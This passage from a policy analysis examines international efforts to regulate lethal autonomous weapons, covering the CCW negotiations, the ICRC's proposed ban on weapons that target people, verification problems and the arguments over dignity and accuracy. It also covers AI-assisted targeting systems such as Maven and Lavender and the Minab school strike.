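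A swarm's effects are harder to anticipate and to limit than a single drone's. The December draft covered "one or more weapons" that are "functionally integrated", so forty drones that share their data could count as one system. It did not say whether a cap on engagements applies to each drone or to the whole swarm. With a cap of one strike per drone, the swarm could make forty strikes before anyone noticed that the first was a mistake. If one drone labels a bus as a troop carrier and the rest accept the label, the drones provide no check on one another. Trials of a single drone reveal little about how forty will interact. A navy might argue that it can confine the swarm to an empty stretch of sea, where even the worst outcome would be tolerable. That would limit the effects without anticipating them in detail, and the draft required both.

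*A system that keeps learning in the field* undermines the tests its user relies on, because they were done before the software changed. The December limit on changing mission parameters would have only partly addressed this, because a munition might keep the parameter "attack army lorries" while gradually changing what it classifies as an army lorry. During the last week of talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a provision allowing only humans to change a system's targets and mission parameters, but France later listed limits on such changes among the missing elements.

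One defensible arrangement would be to stop the weapon from learning during a mission and test the updated version before the next mission. An army that updated the software overnight with data from the day's strikes and relaunched the weapon the next morning without new tests could hardly claim to anticipate its effects. States have not agreed on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review.

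### Whether the prohibitions add anything to existing law

Critics can object that a ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL adds nothing to existing law. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks by any means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. Türkiye took much the same view of the agreed elements, joining the consensus on the understanding that they create no new obligations and that "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing IHL.

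The ICRC defends the rule as a way to put the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The test under existing law is whether an attacker can limit a weapon's effects. The word "anticipated" adds a test of what the user knew before switching the weapon on, which is where autonomous weapons cause the most difficulty. The duty to weigh expected harm arguably implies this test already, but stating it gives lawyers and engineers a definite question to answer. Austria also argued for common rules on the practical ground that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

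Türkiye's statement suggests that a restatement would have some effect. Türkiye, like the United States, is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Its delegate insisted that each "must" applied only as far as a state's existing obligations went, and declined to accept that the wording reflects customary law binding on every state. A government would have little reason to make that reservation if it thought the text was already fully binding on it.

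Still, the objection is strong against the current text. The group removed a ban on making and selling unlawful LAWS, which would have applied long before any attack. Limits on area, duration and the number of engagements would give commanders guidance that general law does not, but in December they were recommendations without figures. Under what remains of the first tier, each government still judges whether its own weapon meets existing law.

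### What each side wants, and the mandate of November 2026

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It regards human control as important for compliance with IHL, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. The United States wants the group to explain in detail how existing IHL applies and which measures help states comply. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the US objection that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of IHL. Both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

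*China*'s position has been less clear. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among 40 countries calling for new law, though China's call covered only the use of these weapons. In a 2022 working paper, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by several traits, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all these traits to be unacceptable, a ban on unacceptable weapons would leave out nearly everything that armies now use. At the September meeting, China said only that it supported further rules within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to all.

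Supporters of a treaty wanted negotiations to begin at once. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate for this before the November review conference. Panama doubted that a group without such a mandate was worth the money, and suggested cutting it to five days of meetings. Switzerland would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. ICRC (2026), a summary of its working paper, adds that states should allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature". This would allow attacks on a tank but not on a house that soldiers are using as a headquarters, which a sensor cannot easily tell from any other house.

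In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, that called for negotiating an instrument, according to an ICRC statement cited by Anews. Other counts are lower because they measure firmer commitments. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, reported that 130 countries favoured a binding instrument in August. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 that were ready to move to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW.

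None of these majorities could decide the matter under the consensus rule. The review conference ended on 21 November and gave the GGE a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" that kept a binding treaty possible.

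Supporters might be able to get round a veto by using Article 8 of the CCW. Stop Killer Robots explains that under this article, the UN Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree to a proposal for one. A majority is 65, and Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties as supporters, but some of them may support negotiations only if the major military powers take part. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which opponents could interpret as requiring consensus.

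### Verifying a software setting

Even a binding treaty would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and measure their range, but a drone that requires human approval before it strikes may look exactly like one that does not. The difference may be a setting that a technician can change in minutes, or a software update installed after the inspection.

Inspectors would at least need to examine the software, which governments guard closely. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the agreed report should require states to share source code or training data. Even full access would not settle the question. A neural network is software that gets its behaviour from training on examples, so reading its code does not show how it will classify a lorry seen through smoke.

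An attack leaves little evidence of how the weapon selected its target. A missile can leave the same crater whether a person aimed it or it selected its own target. The best evidence would be the weapon's own records, if it keeps any, but the attacker usually holds those. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people took part in a particular attack. The group deleted "traceability", the word most directly concerned with such records.

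The chair's test of capability makes part of the problem easier, because inspectors would only have to prove that the system could find and attack a target unaided, not which mode the crew had used. They could look for the necessary sensors and computing power on board. But many remotely piloted drones carry the same equipment for navigation, and an update could later enable them to find and attack targets unaided.

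The December draft relied on each state to review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. It encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The United States also suggested voluntary exchanges to build confidence. France said that the September report included "verification measures", which may mean national checks like those in the December draft.

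Some of the proposed limits would be easier to check if engineers built them into the hardware. For example, a munition with twenty minutes of fuel and a single warhead can search only for that long and attack only once. States can agree on exact figures for such limits, as they did in the CCW's protocol on mines, as amended in 1996. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

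### The laser and landmine precedents

The CCW parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. General law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether blinding a soldier was worse than killing him. The protocol settled the argument for one type of weapon, which supports the case for specific rules. It also shows what the current text lacks, because a ban only on lasers "incapable of complying with IHL" would not have resolved the disagreement.

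The ban on blinding lasers has largely held without an inspection system, but it was probably easier to keep than a ban on autonomous weapons would be. Armies gave up little, because the protocol covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and still allows laser rangefinders. Autonomy, by contrast, is useful for a wide range of military tasks. Doctors could also examine the victims of a laser attack for evidence of a violation, while wounds from an autonomous strike look like any others.

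Landmines are the closer comparison, since an anti-personnel mine also attacks whoever sets off its sensor. When the CCW parties could agree only on restrictions in 1996, a group of governments led by Canada negotiated a separate treaty banning the mines completely, which they signed in 1997. The treaty defines a mine by what triggers it, so a Claymore, which sprays steel balls, is legal if a soldier fires it by hand but illegal if a tripwire sets it off. States have therefore already banned one way of triggering a weapon while allowing another, and have relied largely on members' own reports to monitor the ban.

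Human Rights Watch proposed the same route for autonomous weapons in 2021. It would free supporters from the consensus rule but would probably leave out the states with the most advanced weapons. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW. India and South Korea also opposed splitting the talks between forums.

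Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the treaty has made using them disreputable even among some states outside it. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave. The treaty forbids its members to use the mines "under any circumstances" but allows them to withdraw on six months' notice, unless they are at war when the notice runs out.

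## Attacks aimed at people

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that search for people to attack. Its proposed wording is nearly the same as that of the landmine treaty, which covers mines that explode at the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". Autonomous weapons could still search for and attack tanks and missiles. The ban would protect soldiers as well as civilians, so it goes well beyond existing law, under which enemy fighters are lawful targets unless they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight.

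### From a principle to a draft clause

In May 2021, the ICRC recommended ruling out the use of autonomous weapons against people, preferably by banning those "designed or used to apply force against persons" (ICRC, 2022). Its reasons included ethical considerations and the legal protection of civilians and of fighters who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because of surrender, capture or wounds. It recommended regulating all other autonomous weapons, and mentioned restricting targets to "military objectives by nature" only as an example of a possible limit.

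The ICRC's next position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), has a section on "enhanced protection for humans", separate from the one on indiscriminate effects. In June 2026, however, the ICRC put weapons that target humans directly among those that pose "an unacceptable risk of violating IHL" (ICRC 2026). That may persuade governments that think existing law is sufficient. But a ban based on risk, unlike one based on ethics, is open to challenge whenever the technology improves.

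The exact wording came in August, in ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would prohibit, "in all circumstances", developing or using a LAWS that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. A target profile is the general description that the weapon compares with its sensor readings before it strikes, as ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* explains. The new wording is narrower than the 2021 version in one respect, because a munition that destroys a crewed tank applies force against persons but is triggered by the tank.

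The working paper also proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. Under IHL, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. An object is military *by nature* if its inherent character is military, as with the ICRC's examples of missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A bridge may qualify by its location, a hotel that an army plans to turn into a barracks by its purpose, and a school from which soldiers are firing by its use. Objects in these other categories can become civilian again while a weapon is searching for them. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops but returns to carrying civilians before the strike.

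The chair's drafts of May and December 2025 contained this restriction, but the July 2026 draft contained neither it nor a ban on targeting people. The ICRC wrote that the two omissions "significantly undermine" the text.

Stop Killer Robots makes the same demand, calling it a prohibition on "anti-personnel" autonomous weapons, and wants meaningful human control over the use of force in general. Article 36, a British campaign organisation, also considers the prohibition critical, but predicted in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that states were unlikely to add it soon. Neither group made the ban a condition for starting negotiations. Acheson reports that some participants at the informal consultation in January 2026 asked for an explicit prohibition.

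The text that governments agreed in September 2026 seems to contain no such ban. The July draft had none, and the reported changes in the last week mostly weakened or removed provisions. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair did not mention one when he summarised the agreed elements a week later. The text prohibits weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but it leaves each government to decide whether a weapon that seeks out soldiers can comply.

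In August, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans, according to Al-Monitor's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026). Such targeting may already have happened in Libya in 2020, when a loitering munition reportedly attacked retreating fighters. ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) mentions the incident, but the UN experts who first reported it did not establish whether the munition had selected the fighters by itself.

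### Surrender, wounds and civilian status

The legal argument for the ban has four steps.

1. Whether the law protects a person depends on what the person is doing and what condition they are in.
2. Sensors register shapes, heat, movement and signals. Software has to infer intention and physical condition from these.
3. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, nobody is in a position to notice that an inference is wrong.
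4. Using such weapons against people therefore carries a significant risk of unlawful killing in almost any realistic battle.

The second step matters most. The ICRC states that autonomous weapons struggle to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon, gives a harder example in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Even an excellent camera image might not show which.

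Weapons that cannot recognise surrender raise a further legal problem. The law forbids attackers from ordering that there be no survivors, which lawyers call denying quarter. An officer who deploys such a weapon has not given that order, but the result may be the same for the soldiers it attacks.

A defender of these weapons can reply that artillery cannot recognise surrender either. The law protects a surrendering soldier whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, and a gun crew fifteen kilometres away is not at fault for missing a white flag. The defender can then argue that if shelling a trench is lawful, sending a munition to search the same trench should be lawful too. There may also be no civilians within miles of the trench, so an army could limit the risk to them by restricting where the weapon operates, as it would with a weapon that attacks vehicles.

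This objection works well against the claim about civilians but less well against the claim about surrender. A shell is in the air for about a minute and never gets close enough to a particular soldier for a gesture to matter, whereas a loitering munition may circle above him for half an hour with a camera pointed at him. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones by signalling to the camera, which worked because a pilot was watching. Engineers could train software to recognise raised hands, but it would miss a soldier whose arms were broken, and enemies would quickly learn to fake the gesture before attacking.

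### What 95% accuracy means in a crowd

Suppose a town has 10,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters. Software classifies each person as a fighter or a civilian and is right 95% of the time for both groups. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any classifier.

The software flags 95 of the 100 fighters. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 civilians, which is 495 people. If a weapon attacked all 590 people flagged, about five out of every six would be civilians, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

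The next table changes one assumption at a time, still with 10,000 people and invented figures.

| Fighters in the population | Accuracy on both groups | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1% | 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| 90% | 95% | 8,550 | 50 | 99% |

The first and last rows describe identical software, so a test result is of little use without information about where the army will use the weapon. The mix of people in the test images also matters. If half of them were fighters, 95% of the people flagged in the test would be fighters, and an officer might reasonably but wrongly expect the same in the town.

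A second check helps a good deal if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. If another such classifier, also 95% accurate, examined the 590 people, about 90 fighters and 25 civilians would remain. But two programs trained on similar images will probably make similar mistakes, and both may mistake a farmer carrying a long tool over his shoulder for a fighter.

Errors like that one do not affect everyone equally. In a statement to the UN talks, Stop Killer Robots argued that developers can reduce bias in such systems but cannot eliminate it, so the worst consequences would fall on groups that already suffer discrimination. Most of the 495 in the town might be young men, or people whose disabilities make them move unusually. Raising the average accuracy would not necessarily help them.

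At 16%, the legal presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian clearly applies. The hard cases are nearer the bottom of the table. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines what the duty to verify requires when a weapon selects the target.

The same calculation applies to a soldier who is right about 95% of people. But soldiers on patrol don't normally shoot everyone who looks suspicious. They can watch for longer, shout a warning or go and ask. The example therefore counts against attacking based on a classification alone, whether a person or a machine makes it, and autonomous weapons are built to attack on that basis.

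### The case that machines would make fewer mistakes

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots should be compared with real soldiers, who are often frightened, exhausted or angry. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it could hold fire until it was sure, whereas a soldier who waits may die. He also argued that a robot would not take revenge for a dead friend, could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow, and could report abuses by the soldiers around it.

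Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would check each intended attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and block any that broke them. He did not claim that such robots existed, and he supported a moratorium until they could do better than soldiers. He opposed a permanent ban because it might rule out a technology that would save civilians. Russia's delegation went further in September 2026, telling the United Nations meeting that it already saw big advantages in such weapons for reducing harm.

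Ramos's own experience supports part of Arkin's case. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

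He nevertheless concludes that a machine should inform such decisions but never make them. He would consider autonomous weapons in uncluttered settings such as the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground, where he thinks machines would lack judgment rather than data. Human judgment failed that day, but one mistake cannot show whether people or machines err more often. The story does show that several sources can agree and still be wrong. A machine that received the same intercepts and sightings might have reached the same conclusion.

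The main weakness in Arkin's argument is that most of the benefit does not require autonomy. A drone pilot in a bunker is not afraid of the person on the screen and can safely wait. Removing the soldier from danger removes that fear, and the ICRC's ban would allow it. Autonomy has an advantage over a remote pilot mainly when jamming cuts the radio link or there are too many targets for the available pilots, which are sound military reasons to want it but not humanitarian ones.

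A panicking soldier's mistakes are limited to that soldier, whereas a fault in a classifier is present in every copy of the software. Engineers can correct the fault in every copy, but no one has found a way to eliminate panic in soldiers. Settling the comparison would require trials in which soldiers, remote pilots and autonomous systems faced the same realistic scenes, including wounded people and people trying to surrender. Until such trials produce results, Arkin's claim is a reason to do research but not to deploy the weapons.

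### The dignity argument

Even if Arkin is right about errors, that doesn't answer the moral objection, which would apply even to a machine that never misidentified anyone. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a version of this objection to the Human Rights Council in 2013.

1. Respect for a person's dignity requires that, before anyone kills them, some human being considers whether there is sufficient reason to end a life and is able to decide against it.
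2. A machine cannot do this. It detects a match with a profile, but does not understand what a life is or what it means to end one.
3. The user of an autonomous weapon has not done it either, because the user chose a profile and not a person.
4. An autonomous weapon that kills people therefore violates their dignity, even if they are lawful targets.

According to an ICRC post on a papal encyclical, automating attacks on people is wrong because it treats a person as "a thing to be processed rather than someone to be reckoned with". The ICRC also holds that handing decisions about these attacks to machines diminishes the moral agency of the people who use them.

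Critics usually dispute the first step, that dignity requires considering each person individually. Gunners who shell a trench rarely know who is in it and do not consider the soldiers one by one, and nobody considers the victim of a landmine. If dignity required individual consideration, most killing in modern war would violate it, including much that the ICRC does not propose to ban. The critics also doubt that being killed by a terrified or vengeful soldier is any more dignified. And if a machine did kill fewer civilians, the people it spared might not agree that their lives mattered less than how soldiers die.

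Supporters can weaken the first step to require only that somebody consider the particular attack, at its place and time. The gunners' commander does that, but so does a commander who sees a trench full of soldiers and immediately sends autonomous munitions into it. The weaker version rules out a munition that searches a large area for hours and kills people nobody knew were there, which is a serious restriction but not a ban on all autonomous attacks on people. To justify a complete ban, supporters need to explain why being selected by a machine is worse than being hit by a shell that selects no one. Many people feel that it is, and perhaps being singled out by something that cannot understand what it is doing is a distinct wrong, but the argument as it stands does little to explain why.

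### The spread of cheap weapons

A few grams of explosive in the right place can kill a person, while destroying a tank might take several kilograms. A small commercial drone can carry the smaller charge, along with a camera and a cheap processor. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and an attacker would no longer need a pilot for every drone, so a small group could attempt attacks that once required hundreds of people. The argument also depends on weapons spreading beyond the armies that first buy them. The ICRC warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse these weapons, as experience with other weapons suggests, and that criminals and terrorists may use them too. It adds that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

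If this is right, a ban would help by preventing mass production and making the weapons disreputable. One objection is that terrorists will not obey a treaty and can buy the parts in a shop. The major arms producers may not obey one either. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments in November 2026, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

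A more awkward objection is that the ban would still allow munitions that search for military vehicles. These carry a camera, a processor and explosives, and someone with the right training data could make them search for people by changing the software. The ban therefore wouldn't make the hardware scarce. It could still keep armies from developing, testing and stockpiling the anti-personnel software, which is probably the hardest part for an armed group to make well. It is hard to say how much that would slow the spread of anti-personnel versions, because image-recognition software that detects people is already an ordinary commercial product.

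### A tank, a lorry and a radar

A crewed tank is the clearest example of the line between people and objects. Both of the ICRC's clauses permit the attack, because the tank is a military objective by nature and the tank triggers the weapon. The attack will probably kill three or four people. Someone who accepts the strong form of the dignity argument should object, since the crew figure even less in the weapon's targeting than a man on foot would. The legal argument better supports this distinction. A tank is hard to mistake for anything civilian, nearly everyone who rides in one is a soldier, and a crew that wants to surrender can climb out and walk away. An infantryman cannot leave the target in this way, because the weapon's target profile is his own body.

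*A lorry with an unknown driver* is a harder case. An army's own lorry is a military objective by nature, even if the driver is a civilian contractor, though the driver's likely death then counts in the proportionality assessment. A civilian lorry that the army has hired to carry shells is a military objective only by use, so the ICRC's restriction would put it off-limits to autonomous weapons, even though it may be the same model as the army's own. Armies that drive ordinary pick-ups, as many do in Ukraine, would get some protection from the rule if their enemies followed it. If their enemies identified targets by the shape of the vehicle, civilians who drive the same pick-ups would be in danger.

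The target profile can also include people when the target is an object. Suppose the software attacks only lorries with a warm body in the cab, because an occupied lorry is more likely to be carrying something. The target is still a lorry, but the profile now partly represents a person. That weapon would be illegal under a strict reading of the ICRC's clause.

A munition that homes on radar signals can kill a soldier beside a radar without detecting him. Weapons of this type, such as the Israeli Harpy, have existed for decades. The soldier's death is incidental, and because he is a lawful target, it does not count as civilian harm. If engineers programmed the munition to circle until a technician came out to the radar, his presence would trigger the strike and the clause would forbid it. But a commander could get much the same result by launching an ordinary radar-seeking munition when the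 shift changes. The radar signal would still trigger the strike, even though the commander's aim was to kill people. The phrase "designed or used" does not clearly cover this case, because the words that follow it concern the trigger and the profile, not the commander's motive.

The clause restricts what the machine looks for but does not prevent autonomous weapons from killing people. This makes it easier to apply than a ban on "force against persons", because testers can examine a target profile but not a motive. It also makes the clause fit the legal argument, about what machines can recognise, much better than the argument about dignity.

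### Public opinion in nine countries

Campaigners often appeal to public opposition to killer robots. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, tested how far that opposition extends. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

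Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The three non-lethal uses were finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys "enemy units" without human intervention.

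In every country, respondents rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the fully autonomous defence system came last. Its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, and the British average is below 4 but not below 3.5. The gap between ratings of lethal and non-lethal uses was larger in the European samples than in China and Taiwan. Only about 5% of the variation in overall support was between countries, so support varied far more within countries than between them.

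The researchers also measured principled opposition to lethal autonomy by asking whether people agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This opposition had almost no relation to support for the six uses taken together. It predicted lower support for the autonomous defence system, with a standardised coefficient of −0.17, in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Believing that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor of support for that system, at 0.74. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to military uses, perhaps because they feared that rivals would have the technology first, though a single survey cannot establish why.

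These results give campaigners some support, since removing the human from lethal force was less popular than everything else on the list, but they do not show majorities against it. The survey asked only one question for each combination of lethality and automation, so differences in the results may partly reflect wording. It also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more immediate reasons to hold an opinion. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have provoked stronger principled opposition than a defensive one. The term "enemy units" could mean tanks or soldiers. To find out whether the public shares the ICRC's distinction, a survey would have to describe the same autonomous weapon twice, once attacking empty vehicles and once attacking people on foot.

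## Choosing and approving targets with AI recommendations

The proposals on autonomous weapons concern machines that select and attack targets by themselves. Much of the software that armies now use in targeting only recommends targets. A person approves the recommendation, and an ordinary bomb or missile strikes the target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. US Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, had reportedly drawn up the coordinates they flew to. Neither the CCW drafts nor the ICRC's clause on targeting people would have applied to these missiles.

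A red line that covers only autonomous weapons leaves strikes that AI recommends and a person approves to general law, on the assumption that the person's approval is a real check. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a briefing for UN discussions in June 2026, Human Rights Watch doubts that approval is always a real check. The briefing covers software that helps to identify targets, select them and estimate the harm to civilians, but not autonomous weapons.

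### From data to a recommended target

The American system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). It brings satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals into one display, then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and plans groups of strikes. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the text of a Bloomberg investigation, describes Maven as a step after intelligence comes in and before the later reviews. In past wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they did much of that work in several minutes.

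The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said AI helps his staff process vast amounts of information and people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Human Rights Watch cites Pentagon figures showing a surge in the use of Maven during the campaign. But most of what is known about how Maven handled particular targets comes from anonymous officials.

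Press accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, does when it works with Maven. Military Times reports that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both accounts may be true, since ranking a list is different from creating it. But a red line based on function would treat these tasks differently. Identifying points of interest belongs to the "find" step, which most proposals leave to machines. Ranking targets and drafting legal justifications belong to the "target" step, and the drafting is part of a military lawyer's job.

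According to Defense Department data also cited by Military Times, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. Accuracy changes with the weather, the sensor and the object, so this average is a poor guide to any particular target. Still, 60% is too low for an officer to treat an identification as settled.

Israel's best-known systems are Lavender and the Gospel. Human Rights Watch describes both as software that draws inferences from data, for example to classify people or objects. Public knowledge of Lavender comes largely from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that the system flagged tens of thousands of people as suspected members of Palestinian armed groups. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person before a strike and often confirmed only that the target was male, although they knew that some of the people were wrongly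 flagged. One officer described the role as a rubber stamp.

These are journalists' accounts of what officers told them, which Human Rights Watch repeats but does not present as its own findings. In its own September 2024 research on Gaza, Human Rights Watch examined four digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Since then, other armed forces have adopted similar methods. In 2025, British forces tested a prototype called ASGARD at a NATO exercise in Estonia and said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. In Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign.

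### The strike on the school in Minab

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Guards facility when the war began.

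The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg, gave the fullest account of how the school became a target. They described several small failures that added up. The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Someone fed the outdated record into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site was then among those recommended for the first day. Later reviews did not catch the mistake.

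Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had meanwhile dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it's unclear whether one would have prompted a warning.

The same officials said some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

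The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a different account, which came from three CNN sources. They said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if the people who dismissed them were not the people who later trusted the list. The remedy depends on which account is right, because engineers can add a missing warning, but adding another would do little to stop officers from overriding the warnings they already have.

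In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding. According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission rejected the explanation that the missiles had hit the school by accident during an attack on the base next door. That agrees with the Pentagon officials' account that the missiles hit the intended building, but the building had been misidentified. The mission also found that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

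The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials planned to withhold the internal report until after the elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions to force its release.

| Question | Best-supported answer | Basis |
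|---|---|---|
| Did American missiles hit the school? | Yes | Unnamed Pentagon officials; UN mission |
| Did AI mistake the school for a base? | No evidence of it; the wrong label came from an old record | Unnamed officials in the Los Angeles Times |
| Did the site pass through Maven? | Yes, and it emerged as a recommended target | The same officials |
| Did staff rely on Maven to catch errors? | Some did | The same officials |
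| Did staff ignore alerts about old intelligence? | Reportedly | Three CNN sources in The New Arab |
| Did Claude rank this site or draft its legal case? | Not established | Press accounts differ on its general role |
| Did software decide on the strike by itself? | No evidence of it | The New Indian Express |

Former officials told the news outlet Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame. This is compatible with the later finding of over-reliance, because software can contribute to a bad strike without malfunctioning. It can speed an incorrect record through the targeting process, with fewer people handling it. Even without Maven, a slower staff using the same database might have mistakenly targeted the school, although it would probably have prepared fewer targets and spent longer examining each.

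### When approval becomes nominal

An army can work out how many people it needs to check a stream of recommendations:

reviewers needed = recommendations per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each review, the reported figure for Lavender, can review 180 recommendations an hour, compared with six at ten minutes each. If "tens of thousands" of nominations meant 30,000, the army would have to review about 179 an hour to finish in 21 eight-hour working days.

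| Time per review | Total officer-hours | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 167 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 2,500 | 15 |
| 10 minutes | 5,000 | 30 |
| 1 hour | 30,000 | 179 |

The total and the schedule are assumptions, but whatever their values, spending ten minutes on each person takes thirty times as many officers as spending 20 seconds. Thirty officers are not many for a national army, although officers who know the intelligence well are scarcer. If the reported 20 seconds is accurate, it seems to reflect a judgement about how much checking a nomination deserved more than a limit imposed by the workload.

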